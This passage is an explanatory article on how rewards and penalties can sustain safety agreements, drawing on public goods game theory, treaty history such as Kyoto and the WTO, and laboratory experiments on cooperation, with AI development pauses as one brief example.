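# Combining rewards and penalties to keep parties to a safety agreement

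## Why parties break agreements they want others to keep

In a safety agreement, several parties each accept a burdensome precaution because all of them are better off if everyone takes it. For example, countries agree to cut emissions, or AI developers agree to hold a system back until they have tested it. Such agreements are hard to sustain even when every party prefers the agreement to having none, because the protection reaches everyone, including a party that skips the precaution, while the burden falls only on those who take it. Economists call a party that enjoys the protection without contributing to it a free rider. Rewards for joining or keeping an agreement (the "carrot") and penalties for breaking it or staying outside (the "stick") both work against free riding.

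David Hume wrote around 1740 that two neighbours can easily agree to drain a meadow they share, because each can see that the project will fail if he doesn't do his part, but that a thousand people can't, because each "would lay the whole burden on others". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* distinguishes between contributing resources, such as paying for a lighthouse, and refraining from something, such as polluting. Safety agreements mostly belong to the second kind. Vilfredo Pareto described the temptation in such cases in 1916. He wrote that if everyone refrains except one person, the community loses very little, and that person gains far more than his share of the loss.

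### Five parties and a common pot

The public goods game is the standard way to quantify this. In a five-party version, each party may pay 1 unit into a common pot. An organiser doubles the pot and divides it equally among all five, whether or not they paid. If everyone pays, the pot grows from 5 to 10 and each party receives 2, for a net gain of 1. If one party doesn't pay, the pot grows from 4 to 8 and each party receives 1.6, so the free rider gains 1.6 while the other four gain only 0.6 each.

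| Other parties that contribute | Net gain from contributing | Net gain from not contributing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.6 |

The gap is 0.6 in every row because each unit a party contributes is doubled and then split five ways, which returns only 0.4 to that party. In *First carrot, then stick*, Chen, Sasaki and colleagues (2015) write the gap as c(1 − r/n), where c is the contribution, r the multiplier and n the number of parties. The dilemma exists whenever r is more than 1 and less than n.

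A party that is certain the other four will pay still does better by not paying, so the incentive to break the agreement does not depend on distrust. If all five reason this way, each ends up with 0 when it could have had 1.

With only two players, the same structure is the prisoner's dilemma. *Institutional Incentives for the Evolution of Committed Cooperation* (Han, 2021) uses a version in which two players who cooperate get 1 each and two who defect (refuse to cooperate) get 0 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both get less if they both defect than if they both cooperate.

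In a safety pact, contributing to the pot corresponds to taking a burdensome precaution, such as a delay for testing. Suppose a party loses 1 unit by delaying, but the delay lowers a shared risk, which benefits each of the five parties by 0.4 units, including the one that delays. The group gains 2 units in return for the 1 unit lost, but the party that delays ends up 0.6 units worse off.

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) explores how well AI safety fits this pattern, drawing on climate change, nuclear safety and global health. At least one developer, Anthropic, already describes its position in these terms. It had promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the company replaced this policy in February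 2026 and gave a collective action problem as its main justification. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". A company that would rather not pause has an obvious interest in believing this, but the argument could still be right. It also goes further than the game, in which a lone contributor hurts itself but still helps everyone else a little, because Anthropic claims that a lone pause could leave the world less safe.

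The game simplifies in other ways too. Real benefits rarely rise in a straight line with the number of contributors. In a small group, a party's own precaution may protect it enough to be worth taking alone, so it needs no incentive. People also care about more than their own payoff. Many are somewhat reluctant to cheat, but many also hate being the "sucker" who contributes while others don't, and will refuse to contribute for that reason alone.

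### Equal for the recipient, unequal for the giver

Since the temptation is always 0.6, rewards and penalties that total more than 0.6 remove it. A reward of 0.7 for contributing is enough, as is a penalty of 0.7 for not contributing, or a reward of 0.3 together with a penalty of 0.4. Oliver (1980), in *Rewards and Punishments as Selective Incentives for Collective Action*, proved this for a much more general game. Cooperation is rational when reward plus penalty exceeds the net cost of cooperating, regardless of how the total is split between them. This result covers only rational calculation, and Oliver notes that rewards and penalties can affect people quite differently psychologically.

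Rewards and penalties stop being equivalent once someone has to supply them. If each incentive has size M and k of n parties comply, the supplier hands out either M × k in rewards to those who comply or M × (n − k) in penalties to those who don't. Assume for now that a penalty costs the supplier as much as the recipient loses. If M is 0.7 and all five parties comply, rewards cost 3.5 in every round of the pact, while penalties cost nothing. If only one party complies, rewards cost 0.7 and penalties cost 2.8. The two costs are equal when half the parties comply.

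Oliver concludes from this that rewards are efficient where a few contributors are enough, as with lobbying or a charity appeal, and penalties are efficient where nearly everyone has to take part, as with a strike or a vaccination campaign. A safety pact that one reckless party can undo looks more like a strike. But a new pact may start with few parties complying, which is when penalties are most expensive, hence the interest in rewarding first and penalising later.

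A credible penalty may never have to be used. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) gives the example of the United States' 2002 tariffs on steel imports. The World Trade Organization (WTO) ruled against them, which allowed the European Union to respond with tariffs on politically sensitive American goods, such as Florida citrus fruit. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to begin.

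Penalties that take few resources to impose still have drawbacks. Oliver points out that when compliance is high, pursuing the last few violators may not be worth the effort for anyone; enforcement then lapses, and violations spread until enforcement becomes worthwhile again. Penalties also cause resentment. A penalized party may retaliate or come to dislike benefiting the others, even though the group still needs its cooperation. And where verification (the means by which parties check on each other) is poor, some penalties will fall on parties that complied.

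### Joining and keeping

The game so far has included all five parties. Real parties can usually refuse to sign, which changes what a penalty can do.

Suppose the five consider a pact that fines any member 0.7 for breaking it. If all five join, a member nets 1 by keeping the pact and 1.6 − 0.7 = 0.9 by breaking it, so members will comply. But the fine doesn't give parties a reason to join, because a party that never signs pays no fine and nets 1.6 if the other four carry on without it.

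A reward for members that comply can do better. A reward of 0.7 raises a compliant member's payoff from 1 to 1.7, just above the outsider's 1.6. But this works only if the money comes from outside the group. If the five members fund the reward through an equal fee of 0.7 each, every member gets back what it paid, nets 1 again, and would rather be outside. The remaining option is to extend the penalty to non-members, for example through trade restrictions. An outsider that loses 0.7 is left with 0.9, less than a member's 1, so joining becomes the better choice.

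The other four could not credibly threaten to abandon the pact unless everyone signs, because four parties who keep a pact among themselves still net 0.6 each and are better off continuing than giving up. If they did mean the threat, the fifth party would get 1 by joining and 0 by refusing, and the five would be in the position of Hume's two neighbours. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, had a rule of this general type, under which its emission limits became binding only after enough countries had ratified. Barrett judged that the rule did little to change what countries did.

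An agreement must make a party better off joining than staying out, given what the others will do in either case. Once the party has joined, it must also be better off keeping the agreement than breaking it.

The Kyoto Protocol failed to secure either full participation or compliance. The United States stayed out. Canada joined and promised to cut its emissions to 6 per cent below their 1990 level, but by 2005 they were 30 per cent above that target and its government had given up on meeting it. The WTO did better because members benefit from low trade barriers, which they can deny to outsiders. That is why the United States never considered leaving during the steel dispute.

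Barrett adds that the agreement must require something substantial. The UN climate convention that preceded Kyoto had nearly universal participation and perfect compliance, but it did not require its parties to cut emissions. Securing participation and compliance may also make an agreement less cost-effective. In *Increasing Participation and Compliance in International Climate Change Agreements*, Stavins and Barrett compared designs for a climate treaty and found that the cost-effective ones were unlikely to attract much participation or compliance, while the ones states would probably implement were poor value.

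### Who pays for enforcement

Incentives can be peer or institutional. A peer incentive is one that a party gives another at its own expense, as when a country puts tariffs on a neighbour that broke a treaty. An institutional incentive comes from a central body with a budget.

In both cases, much depends on leverage, meaning how much the recipient gains or loses for each unit the giver spends. A cash reward normally has a leverage of 1. In Sefton, Shupp and Walker's experiment in *The Effect of Rewards and Sanctions in Provision of Public Goods*, a reward moved money from one participant to another, whereas a sanction cost both the giver and the recipient. Penalties often have higher leverage than rewards. At a leverage of 3, spending a little over 0.2 outweighs the temptation of 0.6.

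Peer incentives face what researchers call the second-order free rider problem. Enforcement benefits everyone who keeps the agreement, so it is itself a public good, and each party would prefer that another supply it. When four of the five parties in the earlier example contribute, getting the fifth to contribute would be worth another 0.4 to each of the four. At a leverage of 1, a party must give up 0.7 to impose a penalty of 0.7, so no party gains by imposing it alone, even though the four together would gain 1.6. At a leverage of 3, the party gives up only about 0.23, so acting alone is worthwhile, but waiting for one of the other three to act is better still.

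Penalising parties that fail to penalise violators raises the same problem again. *Rewards and the evolution of cooperation in public good games* (2013) describes this as an infinite regress, since someone must also bear the burden of the higher-order punishment. The WTO avoided this by giving the right to retaliate to the injured party, which had its own reasons for using it.

The more common answer is a central institution, which can collect the money in advance, before anyone knows who will cheat. Many models assume that such a body exists. Sasaki (2013), for example, assumes a central authority in *The Evolution of Cooperation Through Institutional Incentives and Optional Participation*, which removes the second-order problem from the model. That is reasonable for citizens of a state but a large assumption for an agreement between states, where the institution exists only if the parties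 choose to fund it. An institution also has running costs even when it has nobody to reward, a form of waste that *Coevolutionary dynamics of population and institutional rewards in public goods games* (2023) highlights.

### What it means for a behaviour to last

Several of the models in later sections are evolutionary. In an evolutionary model, members of a population follow different strategies, such as "contribute" or "don't", and collect payoffs from interacting with each other. Strategies that earn more than the average become more common. This process can be cultural as well as biological, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) explains, and in the models here it amounts to copying whoever is doing well. If x is the share of contributors, a common version of the rule (the replicator equation) makes x change at a rate of x(1 − x) multiplied by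 the difference between the two payoffs (the contributor's minus the free rider's). In the five-party game that difference is always −0.6, so the share of contributors shrinks toward zero from any starting mix.

A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone follows it, a few newcomers who try something else do worse and die out. Against any newcomer strategy, the established strategy must either do better against itself than the newcomer does against it, or do equally well and then do better against the newcomer than the newcomer does against itself. These models assume a large population whose members imitate successful strategies, so they are poor guides to what a particular government in a group of five will do next. They are better at showing which arrangements would survive if parties kept trying alternatives.

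With a fixed budget, rewards and penalties also differ in which outcomes they make stable. Sasaki shows that very small incentives of either kind change nothing and very large ones produce full cooperation, but that intermediate rewards and penalties have different effects. Suppose an institution has 1 unit to spend on each group of five, at a leverage of 1, and a lone defector gains 0.6 by not contributing. If the institution spends the unit on penalties, that defector loses the full 1, which outweighs the gain. But if all five defect, each loses only 0.2, and none has reason to change. Universal contribution and universal defection are therefore both stable, and where the group ends up depends on where it began. If the institution spends the unit on rewards instead, the first contributor in a group of defectors receives the full 1 and comes out ahead, but when all five contribute, each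 receives only 0.2 and would gain by defecting, so the population settles at a mixture of contributors and defectors.

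## Laboratory experiments that offered rewards, penalties or both

In laboratory experiments, people respond differently to a reward and a penalty of the same size, and they spend their own money to reward or penalise people they won't meet again. A party that cared only about its own payoff would do neither. Both effects depend on the details of the game. Almost all of this evidence concerns compliance rather than joining, because the experimenters assigned participants to groups they couldn't stay out of. In other experiments, participants vote on the rules, leave the group or pay a deposit.

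### One offer and one response

*The Carrot or the Stick* (Andreoni, Harbaugh and Vesterlund, 2003) compared rewards and penalties in a two-person game. A proposer splits $2.40 with a responder, who must get at least 40 cents. The responder can then pay to change the proposer's earnings. Under the participants' instructions, each cent the responder spends changes those earnings by 5 cents. After an even split, for example, the responder could spend 18 cents either to raise the proposer's earnings from $1.20 to $2.10 or to cut them to 30 cents. Each participant made ten decisions and never met the same partner twice.

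In the experiment's four conditions, responders could raise the proposer's earnings, lower them, do either, or do neither. A responder who cares only about money would never pay to change the proposer's earnings, since the two won't be paired again. A proposer who expects this would keep $2.00 every time.

Responders did pay, both to reward and to penalise. But Andreoni and colleagues found that the option to reward alone had little influence on cooperation. The option to penalise alone had some influence, and the two together had a "dramatic" effect. They concluded that rewards and penalties are complements, meaning that each works better when the other is available. They also found, to their surprise, that responders' demand for rewards depended on whether they could penalise. Adding up the effects of rewards and penalties tested separately would therefore give the wrong estimate of their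 combined effect.

Rewards did poorly here, which is a little odd because they could have made both players better off. If a responder reliably spent 16 cents on rewarding any proposer who offered an even split, the proposer would end up with $2.00, the same as from the most selfish offer, and the responder would have $1.04 instead of 40 cents. But the proposer has to give up 80 cents first and trust a stranger to return the favor. Combining rewards with penalties may have worked so well because the threat of a penalty makes the selfish offer risky too, so the proposer can no longer count on getting $2.00 from it.

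Henderson (2024), in *Auditing with Rewards for Honesty and Punishments for Cheating*, found a related pattern in an online experiment that looks more like an inspection regime. Audits showed that some participants had been honest and others had cheated. A small chance of a large reward for honesty was effective when combined with penalties for cheating, but small rewards were ineffective or backfired.

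### Rewards that fade

The parties to an agreement usually deal with each other for years. Sefton and colleagues had students play 20 rounds in fixed groups of four. In each round, every student had six tokens to keep or contribute to the group. A kept token paid the student 10 cents, and a contributed token paid each of the four members 5 cents. Contributing a token therefore cost the student 5 cents but raised the group's total earnings by 10 cents.

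The first ten rounds had no incentives. For 27 of the 36 groups, each of the last ten rounds added a second stage, in which students saw what the others had contributed and received six more tokens to keep or spend on changing one another's earnings. Nine of these groups could only reward, nine could only penalise, and nine could do both. The other nine groups had no second stage. The leverage was 1, so a token worth 10 cents to its owner added or removed 10 cents. A student earned 30 cents more by contributing nothing than by contributing everything, so three groupmates who each spent one token on a penalty would cancel the gain. The computer shuffled the order in which contributions appeared every round, which kept students from building a reputation or retaliating for earlier rounds.

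Contributions fell from 53 per cent of tokens in the first round to 44 per cent in the tenth, then rose in all the groups that gained a second stage. Groups that could penalise, with or without rewards, kept contributing more than half their tokens. Groups that could only reward did well until round 17, when their contributions began to collapse, ending below those of the groups with no incentives. The groups with both instruments had the highest contributions and the highest earnings. Averaged over the ten rounds, only their contributions were significantly higher, at the 5 per cent level, than those of the groups without incentives. With nine groups per condition, the evidence for penalties alone is weaker than it looks in the graphs.

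Students largely stopped rewarding each other. In the reward-only groups, they spent 41 per cent of their second-stage tokens on rewards in the first of these rounds and 3 per cent in the last. Spending on penalties in the penalty-only groups fell more slowly, from 31 to 16 per cent. Where both were available, spending on rewards fell from 42 to 8 per cent, while spending on penalties rose from 8 to 10 per cent. This shift from rewards towards penalties matches the order that Chen, Sasaki and colleagues recommend, based on their model, for an institution's budget.

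This is puzzling because the rewards worked on the people who received them. In the reward-only groups, each token of reward went with an increase of about one token in the recipient's next contribution, compared with only about a tenth of a token for each token of penalty in the penalty-only groups. But a giver who spends 10 cents on a reward gets back only 5 cents, through the extra token in the common account, while the other members share the rest of the benefit without paying. This is the second-order free rider problem again, and it seems to have gradually discouraged the givers.

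By the same calculation, a penalty returned even less than a reward, about half a cent for 10 cents spent, yet students kept penalising for longer. Anger may be part of the reason. Another part is that the threat of a penalty can change behaviour before anyone is penalised, and this effect would not show up in how people respond to the penalties they receive. Students also agreed more about whom to penalise than about whom to reward. Penalties grew heavier the further a contribution fell below the average of the other members, whereas rewards hardly grew with the size of a generous contribution.

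### Rewards that last

Rand, Dreber and colleagues (2009), in *Positive Interactions Promote Public Cooperation*, suspected that such designs put rewards at a disadvantage by hiding who had done what. They recruited 192 people from Boston-area colleges to play 50 rounds in groups of four. Members kept the same identification numbers throughout and did not know when the game would end. In every round, each member received 20 units, and the experimenters multiplied contributions by 1.6 and shared them equally. Each member could then pay 4 units to give another member 12 or to take 12 away, a leverage of 3, and made this choice separately for each of the others.

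Contributions declined in the groups without a second stage and stayed high in all the others, whether members could reward, penalise or do both. Rewarding became more common over the 50 rounds and penalising less common. Members who could only reward earned significantly more than members who could only penalise. The lowest-earning group with rewards earned more than the highest-earning group with penalties. Adding penalties to rewards did not further increase contributions or earnings, which conflicts with what both Andreoni and colleagues and Sefton and colleagues had found.

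The groups' earnings are not directly comparable, because rewards were themselves a source of income. When two members rewarded each other, each paid 4 units and received 12, a net gain of 8, so a member who did this with all three partners gained 24 units a round. If everyone contributed fully to the common pot, each member gained only 12 units a round, because 20 units became 32. Groups with rewards could therefore earn up to 56 units per person each round, and groups with penalties only 32. Rand and colleagues found no significant difference between the two when they compared earnings as a share of the maximum possible.

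Members of the reward groups could also penalize each other by withholding rewards. Once members routinely reward each other, if one withholds a reward, the other person loses 12 units, as they would from a penalty, and the one withholding it saves 4 units instead of spending 4. A free rider gains 12 units by contributing nothing, so a single partner who withholds a reward is enough to cancel the gain. Rand and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that people may mostly punish each other this way, since it is less aggressive and does less damage to a relationship they want to keep. WTO members can similarly penalize one another by withdrawing market access.

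However, Stoop, van Soest and Vyrastekova (2011), in *Carrots without Bite*, found a limitation when they loosened one constraint. Their groups of five played a game that resembles fishing in a shared lake, in which each person's effort lowers everyone else's catch. Afterwards, members could send each other tokens that were worth more to the recipient than to the sender. Identities were fixed, as in the Boston experiment, but members could send all their tokens to one person, whereas the earlier participants had made a separate yes-or-no choice about each groupmate.

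Members sent many tokens, and more as the game went on, but the lake fared no better than when rewards were unavailable. Members had paired off early and were trading tokens with their partners, largely regardless of how much those partners fished. Stoop and colleagues argue that a member who cut off a partner for overfishing would have lost a profitable exchange, while the whole group would have shared the benefit. The Boston data contain a hint of the same pattern. In the one reward group where contributions to the common pot collapsed, three of the six pairs went on rewarding each other. Governments with valuable trade between them could easily end up in this position, each unwilling to jeopardise the trade over a breach of some other agreement.

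### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Leverage | Who meets whom | Rewards alone | Penalties alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andreoni and colleagues | 5 | A new partner each time | Little effect | Some effect | Large effect |
| Sefton and colleagues | 1 | Same group, identities hidden | Early rise, then collapse | Contributions hold up | Highest contributions and earnings |
| Rand and colleagues | 3 | Same group, identities known | Contributions hold up, high earnings | Contributions hold up, lower earnings | No better than rewards alone |
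| Stoop and colleagues | More than 1 | Same group, identities known | No effect on the shared problem | Not tested | Not tested |

Rewards lasted when leverage was high and the same people met repeatedly, because two people who rewarded each other then came out ahead and had a reason to continue. Rewards didn't last among strangers, even with high leverage, or among people who met repeatedly at a leverage of 1. But rewards kept the public agreement going only if people reserved them for those who kept it, and the fishing experiment shows that people may not do this.

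Penalties also raise cooperation more when they have more leverage and are repeated over more rounds. In *Reward, Punishment, and Cooperation* (2011), Balliet, Mulder and Van Lange collected 187 measurements from 76 papers of how incentives change cooperation. They expressed each as an effect size d, the difference between average cooperation with and without the incentive, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much cooperation varies). For penalties, they list an effect of 0.32 in Sefton and colleagues' experiment and 1.61 in Rand and colleagues', which had three times the leverage and five times as many rounds with incentives. Gächter, Renner and Sefton tested repetition more cleanly by running a penalty game at two lengths. The effect was 0.71 over 10 rounds and 1.95 over 50.

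Across all the studies in the meta-analysis by Balliet and colleagues, the average effect was 0.70 for penalties (95 per cent confidence interval 0.60 to 0.80) and 0.51 for rewards (0.31 to 0.70). Both effects are medium-sized by the conventions of psychology, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. The estimate for rewards comes from only 33 measurements, compared with 154 for penalties. The researchers excluded every condition that used both at once, so their results do not show whether combining them works better.

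Some of its more detailed results matter for the design of an agreement. Incentives had a larger effect when they were costly to give than when they were free. The effect did not differ detectably between incentives from fellow participants and those from a central source. Penalties worked better among people who stayed in the same group than among those who met only once or changed groups after each round.

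The effect of penalties also varies widely around the average. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter ran the same penalty game in many countries, and Balliet and colleagues list effects from 2.14 in Australia to roughly zero in Oman and slightly below zero in Greece and Saudi Arabia. One reason is that in some places low contributors often penalise high contributors. Rand and colleagues note that this is quite common in Greece and Oman and rare in the United States and the United Kingdom.

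*Exploring individual and organizational factors influencing cooperation in commons*, a 2025 scoping review, cites a second meta-analysis, by Jin and colleagues, which also found that both rewards and penalties raise cooperation. The review concludes that it is still unclear which works better.

That is partly because researchers measure different things. The meta-analysis measures cooperation and leaves out what the incentives cost. Penalties do at least as well as rewards on that measure, but they often look worse on net earnings, at least at first. When Sefton and colleagues introduced penalties, the groups that had only penalties became poorer because the penalties destroyed more than the extra contributions brought in. Earnings took several rounds to recover, as the threat of penalties partly replaced their use. Rewards at a leverage of 1 can't cause such a loss, since they only transfer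 money between players.

People who bear the risk but aren't party to a safety agreement care about how many precautions the parties take. The parties also care about how much they have left afterwards. If enforcement makes members poorer for the first few years, it may improve their compliance but give others a reason not to join.

### When incentives displace other motives

People often cooperate without any incentive, out of decency, loyalty or a sense of what the group expects. In the experiment by Rand and colleagues, 4 of the 16 groups without a second stage reached full contribution. An incentive might weaken these motives. Someone who gets paid for a decent act may start to see it as a transaction, and someone under surveillance may conclude that the others can't be trusted. Balliet and colleagues review this literature and add that cooperation may drop once the incentive ends. Their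 list includes two studies by Tenbrunsel and Messick in which a penalty reduced cooperation, with effects of −0.43 and −0.67, although the participants made unpaid choices.

Fuster and Meier (2009), in *Another Hidden Cost of Incentives*, tested whether a reward from outside a group would weaken the penalties that members impose on each other. Their 136 participants, mostly undergraduates, played in groups of four with 20 units per round. Contributing a unit cost the contributor 0.6, the same temptation as in the five-party game. For some groups, each unit contributed also earned a lottery ticket worth 0.2 on average, which reduced the cost to 0.4. All participants played six rounds without penalties, then six more with new groupmates, during which members could pay 1 unit to take 3 from someone else.

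| Average contribution, out of 20 | Without lottery tickets | With lottery tickets |
|---|---|---|
| No penalties | 6.0 | 10.3 |
| Penalties from other members | 14.2 | 15.0 |

The tickets raised contributions by 4.3 units in groups whose members couldn't penalise each other, but made no statistically significant difference in groups whose members could. Of the groups that could penalise, fewer with tickets than without contributed the full amount from the second round on, so the lack of a clear effect was not simply due to groups having reached the maximum.

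Members of groups with tickets penalised free riders about as often as members of groups without them, but more gently, with an average of 2.59 penalty points instead of 4.34. Free riders also responded less to the other members, raising their contributions by 2.02 units from one round to the next, compared with 3.91 in groups without tickets. Fuster and Meier think that high contributors were less angry at those who gave little because their own generosity had earned them tickets, and that free riders felt less guilty because they were already forgoing the tickets. The penalties were gentler from the first round in which they were allowed, before members could have learned that penalising was no longer worth the trouble, which favours reduced anger as the explanation. It is harder to say why free riders responded less, since they may have expected mild penalties.

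Penalties can also displace goodwill. Aquino, Gazzale and Jacobson studied a game in which one player sends another a wage and the other decides how much to cooperate. Players who could use a penalty sent lower wages. Their partners, who had tended to repay trust with cooperation, then cooperated less.

*Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* (2025) pooled four experiments in which 3,099 participants decided how to divide $20 while a third person could punish them. Participants were less likely to split the money evenly when the punisher was paid for punishing. This fits the meta-analytic finding that incentives work better when they cost the giver something. It also fits Balliet and colleagues' explanation for that finding, which is that people respond to an incentive when they believe the giver has the group's interest at heart. An enforcement body funded by the fines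 it collected might have trouble convincing people that it was acting in the group's interest.

None of this shows that agreements should do without incentives. The average effects in the meta-analysis are clearly positive, and they would be negative if displacement usually outweighed the direct effect. When penalties were absent, the lottery tickets did not visibly reduce people's willingness to contribute. Fuster and Meier point out that even in the groups where the tickets failed to raise contributions, reaching the same level with gentler penalties could be an improvement, because penalties destroy wealth. Excluding the value of the tickets, average earnings with penalties were 35.0 units in the groups with tickets and 33.5 in the groups without them, although that difference could be due to chance. The tickets would also have to be paid for in every round, while the cost of a threat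 falls as people come to believe it.

Another reply is that the incentive was too weak. The tickets covered a third of the cost of contributing, so a selfish member still did better by giving nothing, and the group still relied on its members' anger and guilt to make up the difference. An incentive worth more than 0.6 would have made contributing profitable regardless of how anyone felt. Fuster and Meier didn't test one that large, but other results also suggest that strength matters. In the audit experiment, the rewards that backfired were small, and Aquino and colleagues got the best results from strong penalties that the punisher had committed to in advance. The danger seems greatest when an incentive is large enough to change how people see the agreement but too small to make them keep it.

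### From students to firms and states

Most of these participants were students, and the sums were small. Andreoni's pairs divided $2.40 at a time, and Sefton and colleagues' participants earned about $29 each. Fuster and Meier paid about eight times as much per unit as some comparable experiments, and suggest that this may be why their participants contributed and penalised somewhat less than usual. If stakes matter even at that scale, we can't use the size of a laboratory effect to predict what a government would do over a treaty.

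In the laboratory, experimenters report every contribution accurately, while firms and states can conceal what they do. Experimenters also set how much a penalty hurts the target relative to the player imposing it, whereas a country that wants to penalise another must find a measure that hurts the target more than itself. Laboratory players are also alike, so none is too powerful to penalise or too important to lose.

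In one respect, relations between states are closer to the experiment by Rand and colleagues than to the others, because the parties know each other and expect to keep dealing with each other indefinitely. This favours rewards and exposes anyone who imposes a penalty to revenge. Stoop and colleagues describe an experiment by Nikiforakis in which members could retaliate against those who had penalised them. Hardly anyone dared to penalise, and the group did no better than without penalties.

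The findings that rest on anger and guilt are the hardest to apply to ministries and company boards, which don't feel either emotion the way a student does. Politics might still produce a similar effect, since a government whose industry is compensated for complying may face less domestic pressure to act against countries that cheat. Fuster and Meier's experiment can't confirm that conjecture. The findings that follow from the payoffs carry over more easily. Whoever rewards compliance will have to keep paying, and members, whether students or states, will tire of paying for enforcement when most of the benefit goes to others.

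Evidence from outside the laboratory is more limited, but some of it involves stakes that matter to the participants. Foster, Postma and colleagues (2026), in *Testing evolutionary theories of human cooperation via meta-analysis of microfinance repayment*, combined 73 estimates from studies of small-loan schemes in which a group of borrowers is jointly responsible for one loan, so each borrower is tempted to let the others repay. Mechanisms based on punishment had a stronger association with repayment than the others they compared, which included kinship, reciprocity and the choice of partners. The estimates varied greatly between studies, and the correlation doesn't establish that penalties caused repayment, since lenders may impose stricter terms where borrowers were already more likely to repay.

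## Experiments in which players choose the rules, may leave, or pay a deposit

States negotiate the rules of a treaty, decide whether to sign it, and can usually withdraw later. Some experiments give participants one or more of these freedoms. When people choose the rules, they mostly choose ones without penalties, and penalties seem to work less well on people who can leave. A deposit that a party gets back for complying can solve part of this problem, but mainly when the agreement requires every party to pay one.

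### Voting on rewards and penalties

In *Choosing the carrot or the stick?* (Sutter, Haigner and Kocher, 2008), 440 students in Innsbruck played a public goods game for ten rounds in fixed groups of four. Each student received 20 units per round and lost 0.6 units for every unit contributed, as in the five-party game. Where the rules allowed it, a student could then pay 1 unit to reward or penalise another member by 1 or 3 units, depending on the rules. The experimenters imposed the rules on 50 groups and let the other 60 vote on them.

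Voting cost 10 units, which was 5 per cent of what a student received over the ten rounds. Voters could approve of rewards, penalties or neither, and they voted again until everyone voting in the group approved of the same option, which took one group 103 ballots. The result bound members who hadn't voted. No group could choose rewards and penalties together.

| Rule | Groups that ended up with it | Average contribution when chosen | Average contribution when imposed |
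|---|---|---|---|
| *Vote at a leverage of 1* | | | |
| Neither | 25 of 40 | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| Rewards | 10 of 40 | 8.5 | 6.6 |
| Penalties | 5 of 40 | 16.1 | 8.8 |
| *Vote at a leverage of 3* | | | |
| Neither | 3 of 20 | 9.2 | 6.5 |
| Rewards | 17 of 20 | 14.6 | 11.2 |
| Penalties | 0 of 20 | – | 12.1 |

No group chose penalties at the higher leverage, even though imposed penalties nearly doubled contributions. The students had good reason to prefer rewards, because a reward cost the giver 1 unit and brought the recipient 3. Under imposed rules at that leverage, members earned 29.4 units per round with rewards, 24.8 with penalties and 23.9 with neither. People outside a group would care only about its contributions, which did not differ significantly between the two imposed rules, so they had no such reason to prefer rewards.

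At a leverage of 1, by contrast, most groups chose badly. The groups with neither instrument earned the least, and those with penalties earned about 15 per cent more than those with rewards. Some students apparently noticed, since 27 of the 47 abstainers at this leverage who said afterwards that they would vote next time wanted penalties. This suggests that experience would have changed some choices, although Sutter and colleagues take their survey as evidence that it would not have changed them much. They also describe an experiment by Gürerk and colleagues in which individuals could move between groups as often as they liked. Participants joined groups that allowed both rewards and penalties much more often than groups that allowed neither, although the penalties were much stronger than the rewards.

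Groups contributed more under rewards or penalties they had chosen than under the same rules when the experimenters imposed them. The gain was 7.3 units for penalties at a leverage of 1, and 1.9 and 3.4 units for rewards at the two leverages. Only the gain for penalties was significant at the 5 per cent level, and it is surprisingly large given how weak these penalties were. A student gained 12 units by contributing nothing, and penalties from three groupmates could take back only 3. Sutter and colleagues suggest that members who vote for penalties signal that they intend to use them, which makes the threat credible from the first round.

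The groups that chose penalties may also have been more cooperative to begin with. There were only five of them, and one got its rule from a random draw because none of its members had voted. Students who paid to vote contributed about 4 units more than abstainers in the first round, but the difference disappeared from the second round on, and groups with more voters did not contribute more overall. Sutter and colleagues also cite a prisoner's dilemma experiment by Dal Bó and colleagues in which choosing a policy raised cooperation. Choosing the rules probably helps, but five groups are too few to show by how much.

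### How many members must agree to a penalty

Members of an agreement that allows penalties must decide when to use them. *Implementing punishment and reward in the public goods game* (Van Miltenburg, Buskens and colleagues, 2014) compared three ways of deciding. Its 184 students in Utrecht played in groups of four, with the same 20 units and the same temptation of 0.6, but with new groupmates every round. A student could propose to spend 2 points to raise or lower another member's earnings by 6, and spent the points only if the proposal took effect. In some sessions every proposal took effect. In others, at least two of the recipient's three groupmates had to propose the same reward or penalty, and in the rest all three had to.

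| Members who had to agree | Effect of penalties on contributions | Penalties blocked | Effect of rewards on contributions | Rewards blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | +13.9 | none | +6.2 | none |
| Two of three | +10.2 | 58% | +2.8 | 72% |
| All three | +5.9 | 81% | +0.3 | 97% |

The effects are relative to rounds without incentives. They come from a regression that allows for the many contributions of exactly 0 or 20, so they are larger than the differences in average contributions. A case counts as blocked if at least one member wanted to reward or penalise someone but too few others agreed.

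Students were about equally likely to propose a penalty under all three rules, so the collective rules weakened penalties by stopping them from taking effect. Suppose each of the other three members is 70 per cent likely to want to penalise someone who contributed nothing. If each can act alone, the free rider loses 12.6 points on average, slightly more than the 12 gained by not contributing. The average loss falls to 11.5 if two must agree and to 6.2 if all three must, so free riding is profitable under both collective rules.

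Rewards suffered more because, as in Sefton and colleagues' experiment, students became less willing to pay for them over the rounds. Once a few members have stopped paying, the rest can't reach the required number, even if they are all willing to pay.

Collective decisions do prevent misuse. A quarter of the proposed penalties targeted members who had contributed at least as much as the average of the others, and the two collective rules blocked 91 and 98 per cent of these. But when members in Utrecht could act alone, such penalties were too rare to do much damage. In Casari and Luini's groups of five, by contrast, penalties worked better if two of the four other members had to agree. Van Miltenburg and colleagues point out that contributions under Casari and Luini's collective rule were very similar to those under their own majority rule. The results differed because Casari and Luini's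 participants misused individual penalties more, which lowered contributions when members could act alone.

The differences between the decision rules are not statistically significant in the most cautious analysis, which accounts for students in the same session influencing each other. The students couldn't talk, and nobody learned who had withheld agreement, whereas governments can negotiate before a vote and put pressure on whoever blocks it. That should make collective enforcement easier for governments, but they may also have to commit resources before they know whether others will join in, which would make it harder. The WTO combines the two approaches. It rules on violations, which guards against misuse, but leaves retaliation to the injured member.

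### When members can leave

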